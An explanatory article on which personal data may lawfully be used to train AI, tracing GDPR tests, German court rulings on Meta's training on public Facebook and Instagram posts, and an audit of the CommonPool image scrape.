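# Which personal data may be used to develop AI, and which require consent or special protection

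## The tests that sort personal data

AI developers train models on text, images and logs, much of which describes particular people. Three bodies of rules limit what developers may do with this data: European-style data-protection laws, the consumer privacy laws of individual US states, and the ethics rules for research on human subjects. Their drafters wanted to prevent different abuses and mostly did not have AI training in mind, so the rules differ on which records developers may use without consent, which require the person's consent, and which need protection even with consent. The best-known law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The UK has its own version.

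Someone opens a pharmacy's website on a phone and searches for a fungal infection cream by name. The pharmacy's server stores the search term, the time, the phone's network address, an identifier from a cookie, and the next two products the visitor tapped. An ordered record like this of the pages and items a person visited or clicked is called a clickstream. It is a type of behavioural data, which means records of what people do, such as clicks, typing, viewing and movement. The record doesn't include the visitor's name. May a company train a model on it?

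Whether a developer may use a visitor's search on a pharmacy website to train AI depends on which of five tests the developer applies: identifiability, public availability, sensitivity, original purpose, or agreement. A developer who looks only for names would say yes. One who checks whether the record is public would say no, since outsiders cannot see the pharmacy's logs. The search also looks like health data because of what it reveals. The pharmacy collected it to show search results, which is a different purpose from training a model. The visitor probably agreed to something on a cookie banner, which may or may not have mentioned AI.

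### Identifiability

The first test under GDPR-type laws is whether the data is personal, because these laws cover only personal data. Data is personal if it relates to someone who has been or could be identified, from that data alone or in combination with other information. The GDPR's list of identifiers, which the legal scholar Douwe Korff quotes in a draft handbook for data-protection officers (Korff (2025)), includes names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. A company has to consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

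A person can be identified without being named. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. The draft defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. It gives the example of live CCTV of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so the combination identifies that person.

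In another of the regulators' examples, similar to the pharmacy search, several websites send an advertising company the pages each visitor opened, under a pseudonym computed from features of the visitor's device (browser, operating system, screen resolution, time zone). The websites don't send names, network addresses or email addresses. The advertising company can still link visits across the sites and choose adverts for that visitor, so the regulators count the records as personal data for both the websites and the advertising company.

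Pseudonymised data have had their direct identifiers replaced, but someone with additional information can still link them to a person. Anonymised data are data from which no one can reasonably be expected to identify anybody, and the GDPR does not cover them. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and gave some of them to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. In the dispute that followed, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), accepted in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. The comments could be anonymous in Deloitte's hands if it had no realistic way to work out who wrote them. The agency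 still had to tell the commenters that it might share their comments, because that duty arose when it collected them.

A developer who buys the pharmacy's logs with the cookie numbers scrambled might try the same argument, but scrambling the identifiers will probably not be enough on its own for browsing records. According to the EDPB, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. A technique counts as available to the developer if the developer could easily hire someone else to perform it, and a contractual promise not to re-identify people does not have the force of a legal ban. Records with many attributes for each individual, such as clickstreams, are also the easiest kind to trace back to someone. If only some of the people in a dataset remain identifiable, the holder must treat the entire set as containing personal data unless it handles the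 parts separately.

### Public availability

Publicly available data are data that anyone can lawfully access. The pharmacy search fails this test, but a post by the same person describing the infection on an open web forum would pass. US consumer privacy statutes tend to apply this test first. Those of California and Virginia, for instance, exclude information that consumers have lawfully made public from their definitions of personal data, so a company that copies the forum post has very few obligations to its author under these statutes.

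European law has no such exclusion. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a consultation draft, apply the GDPR to any scraping (automated copying of web pages) that takes in personal data, even from pages anyone can read. Posting publicly does not amount to consent to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

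In Europe, the fact that data are public is evidence of what people could have expected. The EDPB accepts that someone who uploads material to an open platform can reasonably expect developers to take it if the platform permits scraping and warns its users about it. That expectation is not reasonable if the platform blocks crawlers and expressly refuses the use of its users' data for AI. Some open sources fall between these cases. For example, the regulators suggest leaving out public online directories of names and addresses if the people listed cannot be considered aware of how exposed they are. Sometimes people do not know that their data are online at all. The European test therefore depends on who published the information and what they understood, and a crawler can rarely determine either from the page.

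### Sensitivity

Sensitive data are personal data that a law protects more strictly than other personal data. The GDPR calls them special categories. The idea comes from European privacy laws of the 1970s, according to *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Lawmakers who knew Europe's twentieth-century history saw that some kinds of information are prone to misuse.

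The GDPR's list of sensitive data covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. It also covers biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person (such as a numerical template of a face), but only when they are used for that purpose. Bank details and location are not on the list, although most people would guard them more closely than their union membership. Other countries define sensitive data differently or not at all. CIPL notes that US federal law has no general definition, while several states have written their own. Some of these states give people a right to limit how companies use such data, and some require consent. Singapore and Hong Kong have no formal list, and in Canada sensitivity can depend on the context.

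The closest ruling on whether a search for a fungal cream is health data concerns a German pharmacist who had sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon since 2017. A competitor sued, arguing that customers had not consented to the use of their health data. The customers had entered only their names, delivery addresses and order details. The CJEU (2024) held that this was health data because the order linked an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses, so someone could deduce something about that person's health. The ruling applies even if the buyer is shopping for a relative, the conclusion is wrong, or the pharmacist has no interest in drawing it. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the court's press summary, adds that the seller must explain the processing clearly and request the customer's explicit consent.

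That case was about orders, and a search is weaker evidence because people also look up medicines out of curiosity or for homework. But the judges asked only whether the data could reveal something about health, and expressly set aside whether the inference was correct. By that reasoning, a search tied to a cookie seems more likely than not to fall inside the category.

This broad reading can make an entire AI training set sensitive. Korff quotes earlier EDPB guidance that treats a whole dataset as sensitive if it contains one sensitive item, in particular where the collector gathered everything in bulk and could not separate the items at the time (Korff (2024), in *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*). Almost any large web scrape would meet that description.

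### Original purpose

The rule of purpose limitation bars an organisation that collected data for one purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The pharmacy logged the search in order to answer it. Tuning its own search engine on old queries, so that misspelled product names still bring up the right cream, is close to that purpose, but selling the log to a company building a general chatbot is far from it. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the GDPR requires a company to weigh the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and any safeguards. The law treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the right safeguards are in place.

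General-purpose models fit this rule badly because their developers often cannot say what the model will eventually do. The EDPB recommends that these developers at least state whether the objective of the development work is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal use or for others. The pharmacy's customer would learn almost nothing from such a statement about where a trace of the search might turn up.

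### Agreement

Research ethics puts consent first. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, begins with the voluntary consent of the human subject. Today an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves or refuses research on human subjects before it starts, normally expects informed consent, meaning that subjects freely agree to a stated use after being told what it involves. But a company that trains a commercial model with its own money may never come before an IRB, because the main US regulation, the Common Rule, applies chiefly to federally funded research.

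Consent under the GDPR has much the same requirements. It must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and for sensitive data it must also be explicit. This is an opt-in system, in which an organisation uses the data only after the person agrees, whereas under an opt-out system it uses the data unless the person objects. The difference matters a great deal because most people never change the default setting.

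The EDPB considers consent mostly unobtainable for scraped data. The developer has no relationship with the people whose data it scrapes and usually could not find them to ask. The regulators still do not rule out using the data, because consent is only one of several ways to make a use lawful under European law.

### How the GDPR combines the tests

A company that handles personal data in the EU needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. There are six:

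- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- legitimate interest

Private AI developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows use without consent when the use is necessary for a lawful aim and people's rights do not outweigh it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that EU member states agreed on 21 October to a proposed article that would explicitly allow AI development on this basis, but that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position before February 2027.

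Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These include explicit consent, medical care, public health, scientific research under a specific law, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The company must also have a basis under Article 6, because satisfying one article does not satisfy the other.

A developer might well persuade a regulator that it has a legitimate interest in training on search logs. But if the pharmacy search counts as health data, the developer would also need an exception. The customer did not make the search public, and a commercial chatbot is not medical care, so in most cases explicit consent is the only exception left.

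Lawyers disagree about how Articles 6 and 9 fit together when a developer relies on legitimate interest. The EDPB treats Article 9 as a set of additional conditions. Korff thinks this is too loose. He argues that most of the exceptions in Article 9 match a particular basis in Article 6 and tighten it; explicit consent, for example, is a stricter form of consent. Three exceptions match no basis in Article 6: records that churches, parties, unions and similar bodies keep on their own members and contacts, data that the person manifestly made public, and data needed for legal claims. In his reading, legitimate interest can support the use of sensitive data only in these three situations. An AI developer could hope to use only the exception for public data, which would not cover a post about someone else's illness.

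On a strict view, nearly every broad web scrape is unlawful, since nobody can scrape millions of pages without collecting such posts. The regulators' July draft offers a way to avoid this result, drawing on a 2019 judgment in which the CJEU held that the Article 9 prohibition binds a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google does not have to vet every page before linking to it, but it must act when the person concerned complains. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning may help an AI developer who collects sensitive data by accident, provided that the activity resembles a search engine's, that the developer could not have known in advance what the scrape would contain, and that it takes precautions. These include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as the developer discovers it, testing whether outsiders can extract personal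 data from the model, and monitoring the model's output after release.

CIPL had already drawn the same comparison in developers' favour, arguing that they, like search engines, only process what others have put online. But the comparison is weak because a search operator that receives a justified complaint can remove the link, while a developer cannot as easily remove what a model has already learned from the page.

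### From collection to the trained model

Personal data can enter a model at several stages. The developer or a contractor first decides what to collect. A targeted scrape follows criteria such as a language or a topic. In an untargeted scrape, the crawler follows every link it finds, and the developer may have little idea what it has gathered. Other data come from outside the open web, such as a company's own logs, purchased clickstreams and hospital records. Software then cleans the data by deleting duplicates and web code, and it can remove anything with a recognisable format, such as a telephone number or a social security number. It is much worse at spotting personal information that has no fixed format, such as the sentence "my sister starts chemotherapy on Monday". The developer then trains the model and, after releasing it, may use people's conversations with it to develop the next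 one.

Up to the start of training, removing someone is a matter of finding the right rows and deleting them. After that it gets hard, and the reason lies in how training works. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program takes a few records at a time, measures how wrong the model's predictions are on them, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols:

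θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(xₜ, θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, xₜ for the records in that step, g for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. Suppose the pharmacy search is among the records at step 1,000. Its direct effect is one tiny shift in the parameters, but the program computes every later shift from parameters that the search has already changed. Therefore, even if the developer had saved that one shift and subtracted it at the end, the result would not be the model that training without the search would have produced.

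The reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. For a large model, that is far too expensive to do each time somebody asks. A developer can plan ahead by splitting the data into portions and training a separate component on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one component, but the combined model often performs worse. Researchers are also working on "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. The EDPB says these may one day replace retraining, if they can guarantee deletion. For now, it acknowledges in its draft, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". Developers can already filter the output, which stops the model from printing the information but leaves its parameters unchanged.

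The timing of the five tests matters as much as their content, because when a person opts out after a model has been trained, the opt-out mostly applies to the next model.

### Three views of what the rules are for

The tests rest on different ideas of what is wrong with using someone's data. One is that people should control information about themselves, so a developer who wants it must ask. The Austrian campaign group noyb holds a strong form of this view. Its *AI* (2026) called the member states' October agreement "digital expropriation", which implies that the data belonged to someone and that governments are letting companies take them.

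The usual objection to requiring consent is that asking is often impossible and sometimes harmful. CIPL gives the example of a self-driving car, which films every pedestrian it passes and can't get their consent. Consent can also distort the data. When the EU designed its shared system for health records, supporters of opt-out warned that people who opt in may differ from those who don't, which would make research on their records misleading. The final law favoured opt-out. Defenders of consent can answer that the difficulty of asking doesn't justify taking data without permission, since a developer who can't ask can collect less or use synthetic data. This answer works better against the chatbot developer than against the self-driving car, which has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, although it doesn't have to keep the footage.

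CIPL wants lawmakers to weigh benefits against harms and to judge data by how a company uses them, not by fixed categories. A bank that wants to know whether its lending model turns down too many applicants of one ethnic group needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, and a rule against using such data can allow the discrimination it was meant to prevent. But the company usually does the weighing. It can describe its own benefits in detail, while the people who might be harmed do not know that anyone is weighing their interests. To address this, CIPL calls for structured risk assessment, transparency and controls on a model's inputs and outputs. One of the EDPB's examples suggests that balancing can rule out a use of data. In it, a company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no precautions against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. Still, somebody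 outside the company has to check its assessment, and regulators see only a small share of what developers do.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a third view, contextual integrity, in 2004. Information always moves within some setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom, and on what terms. Whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whether it fits those norms. To examine a flow, one identifies the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it moves. When the customer's search goes to the pharmacy so that the pharmacy can find a cream, the flow fits the norms. When the pharmacy passes the same search to a chatbot company, the recipient and the terms have both changed. It hardly matters here whether the information was secret.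 Anyone can read a post in an open patients' forum, but its author may still have been wronged when it ends up in a training set, because the author was writing to other patients.

Critics object that norms follow habit. If developers scrape the web for long enough, people will come to expect it, and it will no longer count as a violation even though no one agreed to it. (The EDPB's reliance on what people can reasonably expect is open to the same objection.) Nissenbaum answers that existing norms create only a presumption, and that a new flow must be judged by whether it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did. A pharmacy exists partly so that people can seek treatment without embarrassment or fear. If customers stopped searching for embarrassing medicines because a model might learn from their searches, the new flow would fail this test, even if they had grown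 used to it. That seems right for pharmacies, whose purpose hardly anyone disputes, but the test is less helpful for a social network, because users, advertisers and the owner would each describe its purpose differently.

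## Meta's training on public Facebook and Instagram posts

Since 27 May 2025, Meta has been training AI models on what adults in the EU post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It does not ask for their consent, but relies on legitimate interest and lets users opt out. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. The judges had to decide whether Meta needed consent, and what to do about posts that contain sensitive data or describe people who never posted anything.

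### The plan, the delay and the restart

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the plan in March 2024. The Irish regulator is Meta's lead data protection regulator in the EU because the company's European subsidiary is in Dublin. In June, Meta emailed users about a new privacy policy, due to take effect on 26 June. noyb complained to regulators in eleven EU countries that the policy would let Meta use non-public data as well and gave people no effective way to have their data forgotten. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch recalls that Meta had hidden the objection form so well that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. Meta then said that it would use only public content. It postponed the training when the Irish regulator asked it to wait.

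National regulators had no common position on AI training, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion. The opinion, adopted on 17 December, set out general criteria but did not rule on Meta. Meta revised its plan in response, and the Irish regulator gathered comments from its counterparts and recommended more safeguards. The regulator did not prohibit the training, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

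On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would soon start training on adults' public content and on their conversations with its chatbot. It notified users in the apps and by email. They had until 26 May to object, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). The training would cover everything a user had made public since opening the account, including comments, profile pictures, reviews, videos and sound recordings. A later objection would only keep the data out of future training.

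The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction on 12 May. It challenged only the use of public posts, so the judges did not rule on the chatbot conversations. They heard the case on 22 May and decided it the next day.

### The legitimate interest test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so a company does not need special permission to rely on a basis other than consent. A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass three steps, and failing any one of them makes the use unlawful.

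The company must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users. Most commercial products could meet this requirement.

Next, the use of personal data must be necessary for that interest. It must serve the purpose, and no less intrusive method can be just as effective. If a developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. Regulators should also consider whether the amount of data is proportionate to the purpose.

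The last step is to balance the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data are used. They have an interest in controlling their own information, and the EDPB worries that people who feel watched by indiscriminate collection may start to censor themselves. How much their interests weigh depends on how revealing the data are, how much the developer collects, whether the data concern children, and what others might do with the finished model. Benefits to these people can count in the developer's favour.

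What people could reasonably expect matters a great deal in this balance. The EDPB lists several things that bear on it:

- whether the data were public
- whether the person had a direct relationship with the developer
- what the service was for and which privacy settings it offered
- how else the developer might use the model
- whether people knew that their data were online at all

Mentioning a use of personal data in a privacy policy is not enough to make users expect it. In a 2023 case about Meta's personalised advertising, the CJEU had already doubted that "product improvement" could override the interests of users who could not expect such extensive use of their data, particularly children.

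If people's interests would outweigh a developer's, the developer can still pass the balancing test by adding mitigating measures, which are safeguards that reduce the effect on people. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, the ordinary right to object requires a person to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may refuse if it has compelling grounds. An opt-out that requires no reasons and is open before training starts goes further, so it can count. Other measures that can count include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving time between collection and training for people to exercise their rights, and letting people report that a model has reproduced their data. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether these safeguards work, which outsiders find hard to check.

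### How the Cologne judges applied it

The judges readily accepted that Meta's interest was legitimate. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that answers questions in chats, helps people plan holidays and write texts, produces images and sound, and reflects regional customs. An economic interest can be legitimate, and this one was not speculative because Meta was about to start. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office and criticised other parts of the plan at the hearing, agreed that the interest was legitimate.

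The consumer association argued that the training was not necessary because Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on people's exchanges with the chatbot. It also argued that Meta had to show a need for every item of data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta convinced the judges that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and that these were not equally suitable. The judges added that they could not set requirements that no developer could meet, since the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training. They thought scraping the open web would be worse for the people concerned, because Meta's safeguards would not apply there.

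This reasoning gives a developer considerable influence over the result. Meta chose to build an assistant that reflects regional customs, which almost by definition requires regional posts, so its choice of aim largely determined what was necessary. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether social media posts would improve the models much.

In weighing the interests, the judges gave weight to the fact that anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines. Disclosure was therefore unlikely to cause new social or professional harm. They acknowledged that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, and that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. But they thought Meta's safeguards made these risks small enough.

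The law firm Freshfields, whose lawyers welcomed the ruling, lists the main safeguards in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025). Meta removed identifiers such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, and used "tokenised" data in no particular order. Tokenising text means breaking it into short fragments. Every developer of a language model does this, so it is hard to see this as a special concession to privacy. Meta did not dispute that the data remained personal after these steps.

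The judges gave more weight to the opt-out. Facebook users could make all their posts non-public with one setting, and Instagram users could make their accounts private. The judges recognised that some people would lose their audience this way, but users could also leave their posts public and object to the training. They had about six weeks to act. The judges conceded that an ordinary user could hardly assess the technical questions behind the choice, but answered that anyone in doubt was free to object. That answer is fair for people who read the notice, but it doesn't help the many who leave default settings alone.

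Meta had just contacted its users in the apps and by email, so it could have asked them for consent, unlike a web scraper who cannot find the people in the data. In later proceedings in Schleswig, Meta argued that obtaining consent would be disproportionate. The Cologne judges did not have to decide whether asking was feasible, because a company that passes the legitimate interest test does not also need consent.

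### What users could expect

Meta had announced on 10 June 2024 that it would start using public posts for AI training on 26 June. The judges found that anyone who posted publicly from that date onwards had to expect this use, even though Meta then postponed the plan, because its general intention was clear. They found no such expectation for older posts. For years, many users had not known what AI training was, and social networks often promise to protect accounts against scraping. Users also would not expect a company's statement that it improves its products to cover using their posts to build a separate AI model.

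The Hamburg commissioner preferred a later date, 27 May 2025. He also saw a fundamental difference between AI that improves the service people already use and a standalone model that anyone can use.

Meta had submitted press releases from other AI companies to show that scraping was common. The judges refused to let this practice define what people could expect, because an industry's habits may be abusive. This partly answers the worry that expectations follow whatever companies do. But the judges also allowed one announcement from Meta, which Meta had withdrawn, to create an expectation for every later post. A company could therefore create the expectation it needs by announcing its plans early enough, although the EDPB had warned that informing people is not enough by itself.

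Users had no reason to expect that Meta would train AI on their older posts, but the judges found that the option to opt out made up for this. They also gave Meta's interest extra weight because EU lawmakers had said in the preamble to the 2024 AI Act that they wanted Europe to lead in developing trustworthy AI.

### People in other people's posts

Meta said that it left out minors' accounts, but its training set can still include posts about children by adults and institutions, such as a mother's photograph of her son's football team on her public Facebook page or a kindergarten's post showing its summer party. The children had no reason to expect this and cannot prevent it. The mother can object to the use of posts from her account, but the other players' parents cannot object to the use of her photograph. The judges noted that nobody could object to the use of posts on institutional pages,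 such as those of schools, kindergartens and companies.

The judges still allowed Meta to use these posts. They reasoned that a detail appearing only once in a very large dataset will probably not resurface in a model's answers. Meta had also promised at the hearing to leave data out of future training when someone asked for deletion, so that the information would fade over time. The judges considered the remaining interference with these people's rights fairly small.

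Pesch is less confident about children, because some minors hold adult accounts after lying about their age, and she says Meta has no effective safeguards for them. She also found in September 2025 that Meta told users, on its page about objecting, that it might still use information others had posted about them.

### Sensitive data that people have made public

Meta also needs an exception under Article 9 to use sensitive data, because legitimate interest alone is not enough. The judges had no doubt that the posts included such data. They accepted the CJEU's broad interpretation of sensitive data and the rule that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under Article 9's prohibition.

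Meta relied on the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU reads this exception narrowly, requiring that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Finding the data online is not enough, because someone else may have posted them or the person may have misunderstood the settings.

The judges accepted the exception for what users had posted about themselves in public accounts or public posts. They held that the average user must know that anyone can read such posts. A woman who writes on her public profile that she has diabetes has therefore made that fact public. She intended other people to read it, and the exception applies whether or not she also had AI training in mind. Anyone who judges privacy by the setting in which people share information would find that hard to accept, since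 she may have been writing to friends and fellow patients.

The exception does not cover what she writes about her brother's diabetes. The judges explained that the exception rests on a person waiving their own protection, and nobody can waive someone else's. Read literally, Article 9 would have required Meta to have the brother's explicit consent or another exception, and the training would have been unlawful.

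The judges avoided this result by borrowing from the CJEU's 2019 ruling on search engines. They held that if a developer does not target sensitive data, the prohibition applies to data about third parties only after the person concerned asks for removal. They gave two main reasons:

- No large dataset is free of sensitive data, so a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU.
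- When EU lawmakers passed the AI Act, they recognised that such models need vast amounts of text and images. If they had thought the GDPR prohibited this, they would have written an exception.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. The judges noted elsewhere in the ruling that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unchanged. The Act makes one exception, which allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The judges inferred that lawmakers saw no need for other exceptions, but one could as easily conclude that lawmakers chose to permit the use of sensitive data only in that case.

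The CJEU has repeatedly held that a company's lack of interest in the sensitive information makes no difference, but the judges distinguished those cases because they concerned personalised advertising and medicine orders. The EDPB's July 2026 draft is closer to the Cologne court's view, since it also compares some developers to search engines. But Meta would struggle to meet the draft's conditions for accidental collection if, as the judges thought, the data was certain from the start to include sensitive information.

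### The case against the ruling

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Pesch's main legal objection is that the GDPR does not allow anyone to use sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest. She adds that the judges never mentioned Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training. Meta makes its models available to outside developers, so the risks to people whose data is used depend partly on uses Meta does not control. The judges had set aside harms from later uses as too hard to foresee and said people could challenge them separately.

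Pesch also criticises the evidence that the objection form worked. The judges relied on statements by a Meta manager, which they described as formal affirmations. Making a false formal affirmation is punishable under German law. Two people who attended the hearing, one involved on the consumer association's side and the other an independent observer, told her that the statements were informal.

The judges were also reassured by the position of the Irish regulator, which had issued a press release in Meta's favour the night before the hearing. The regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that it deals with many AI companies through what it calls supervision, in which it makes recommendations and monitors what the companies do. Pesch objects that the one-page press release came out of such a consultation, not infringement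 proceedings, and cited no provision of the GDPR. The judges had already addressed part of this criticism. They saw no reason, in urgent proceedings, to reject for German users alone safeguards that regulators had spent months developing for the whole EU.

The consumer association also argued that Meta's plan violated the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without the user's consent. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set but denied that this was combining. The judges agreed with Meta, holding that the prohibition concerns the deliberate linking of one person's data across services, as in an advertising profile. Pesch cites two sources saying that the same judges had called the plan a clear violation during the hearing. She concedes that judges may change their minds after a hearing, but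 thinks they read the law too narrowly, since it is meant to stop dominant companies from profiting from their stores of data.

According to Pesch's sources, the Hamburg commissioner announced at the hearing that he would open an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. After the ruling he dropped the idea, saying he wanted a consistent European position. He kept his legal objections, however, and repeated them when another court asked for his opinion that summer.

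### The Schleswig decision

SOMI, a Dutch foundation that represents consumers, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany, on 27 June 2025, a month after Meta's training began. The court rejected the application on 12 August without ruling on whether the training was lawful (Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court, 2025). The judges considered the matter no longer urgent because SOMI had known of the plan since April but waited until after the training started to apply.

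In explaining why SOMI should have acted sooner, however, the judges discussed what Meta's announcement had already made obvious, and they disagreed with the Cologne court. They thought Meta was very probably breaching Article 9 where users had posted sensitive data about people who had no accounts and had not consented. In their view, the prohibition applies directly to such data, and a company cannot overcome it by weighing interests. The Hamburg commissioner had told them much the same.

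The judges also gave a technical reason. Meta admitted that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, although it called the likelihood extremely low. The judges reasoned that if a model can reveal such data, the data must be in the model and must have been in the training set. They also expected that someone who reprogrammed the model or analysed the training set could partly or wholly undo Meta's removal of identifiers.

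Their strongest objection is to the comparison with search engines. People can search Google for their own name to see whether it links to a page about their illness, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a training set contains a neighbour's post about it. The Cologne solution protects people only after they ask for removal, and those who need it most, because they appear in other people's posts, will usually not know that there is anything to ask for. Meta has used this uncertainty in its defence in the United States. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that the company urged a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over facial data from Facebook and Instagram, arguing in part that the plaintiffs could not show it had used their particular photographs.

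The Schleswig remarks did not affect the outcome of the case, so they have less authority than the Cologne reasoning. But they seem more convincing on third parties' sensitive data, because they follow the wording of Article 9 and do not depend on a guess about what lawmakers would have said.

### What an urgent ruling can settle

Both courts were deciding on urgent injunctions, which German judges grant or refuse after a summary examination. In Cologne, Meta had to show only that its factual claims were slightly more likely to be true than false. The Cologne judges could not refer questions to the CJEU, and they expressly made their reading of Article 9 subject to a possible referral in the main proceedings, where a court examines the evidence in full. Loschelder notes that their decision is final for the injunction. It does not bind other courts, according to Mondaq's *AI models may be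 trained with publicly available data from social networks*.

The two rulings make it hard for campaigners to decide when to go to court. If they apply before training starts, as in Cologne, the judges must assess safeguards that nobody has yet seen in operation. If they wait until training is under way and they know more about it, as SOMI did, they may be too late. Pesch finds it odd that a court would refuse to examine an ongoing alleged violation because the applicant could have challenged it before it began.

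A full trial takes much longer, and the developer has a finished model by the time it ends. According to the EDPB's opinion, regulators must judge case by case how far unlawful training affects the developer's later use of a model that still contains personal data. Another company that adopts such a model should check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful.

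A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. This standard is demanding for Meta's models, since Pesch cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers extracted training data from versions of Llama.

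## What an audit of the CommonPool web scrape found

The Cologne judges thought that scraping the open web would be worse for the people concerned than Meta's use of its own users' posts. Outsiders can seldom check what a scrape contains, because developers rarely publish their training data. One exception is DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that academic and industry researchers released in April 2023. In 2025 a team based mostly at the University of Washington examined a sample and found passports, credit cards, CVs and a picture of a named child unconscious in hospital, although the curators had filtered the images and blurred faces.

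### How the dataset was built

CommonPool draws on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues extracted every image link with alt-text from snapshots dated 2014 to 2022 (*DataComp*, 2023). Alt-text is the short description that web authors attach to an image for people who cannot see it, and it became the image's caption. After removing duplicates, the curators had about 88 billion pairs of links and captions. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion.

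One automatic filter then discarded captions with obscene, sexual or threatening language, and another discarded explicit images. Together they removed about 19% of the pairs. The curators also removed near-copies of the images they planned to use for testing, which left 13.1 billion pairs, and randomly selected 12.8 billion of these to keep. Finally, a program called SCRFD searched each image for faces and recorded their positions. No filter searched for email addresses or identity numbers.

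CommonPool's curators published a table of links and captions, without the images. Anyone who downloads the dataset therefore scrapes the web again, using a script that fetches each image from the site hosting it. The script blurs the faces that the detector SCRFD found, unless the user switches blurring off.

The curators intended CommonPool for a research competition in which teams look for the best subset to train a model that matches images with text. They did not condone its use for commercial products, but the licence they chose allows it. By 2025, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial models used CommonPool. CommonPool overlaps heavily with an older scrape, LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

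### What the auditors found

For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded the smallest official version of CommonPool in April 2025. It is a random sample of one in every thousand entries, 12.8 million in total. About 21% of the links no longer worked. The auditors ran text recognition on the remaining images so that they could search words in pictures as well as captions. They flagged suspicious entries using keyword searches and Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects personal information, then checked flagged entries by eye.

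Presidio flagged about 4,100 captions and 2,800 images as containing government identity numbers, but many of these were random strings of digits. The auditors therefore confirmed examples of identity documents without estimating a total. They found credit cards showing the number, the holder's name and the security code, as well as US driving licences, social security numbers, passports from various countries, and birth certificates, mainly of celebrities. One social security number was in a military document that a social media account in the holder's name had posted. CommonPool had picked up a copy from another site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

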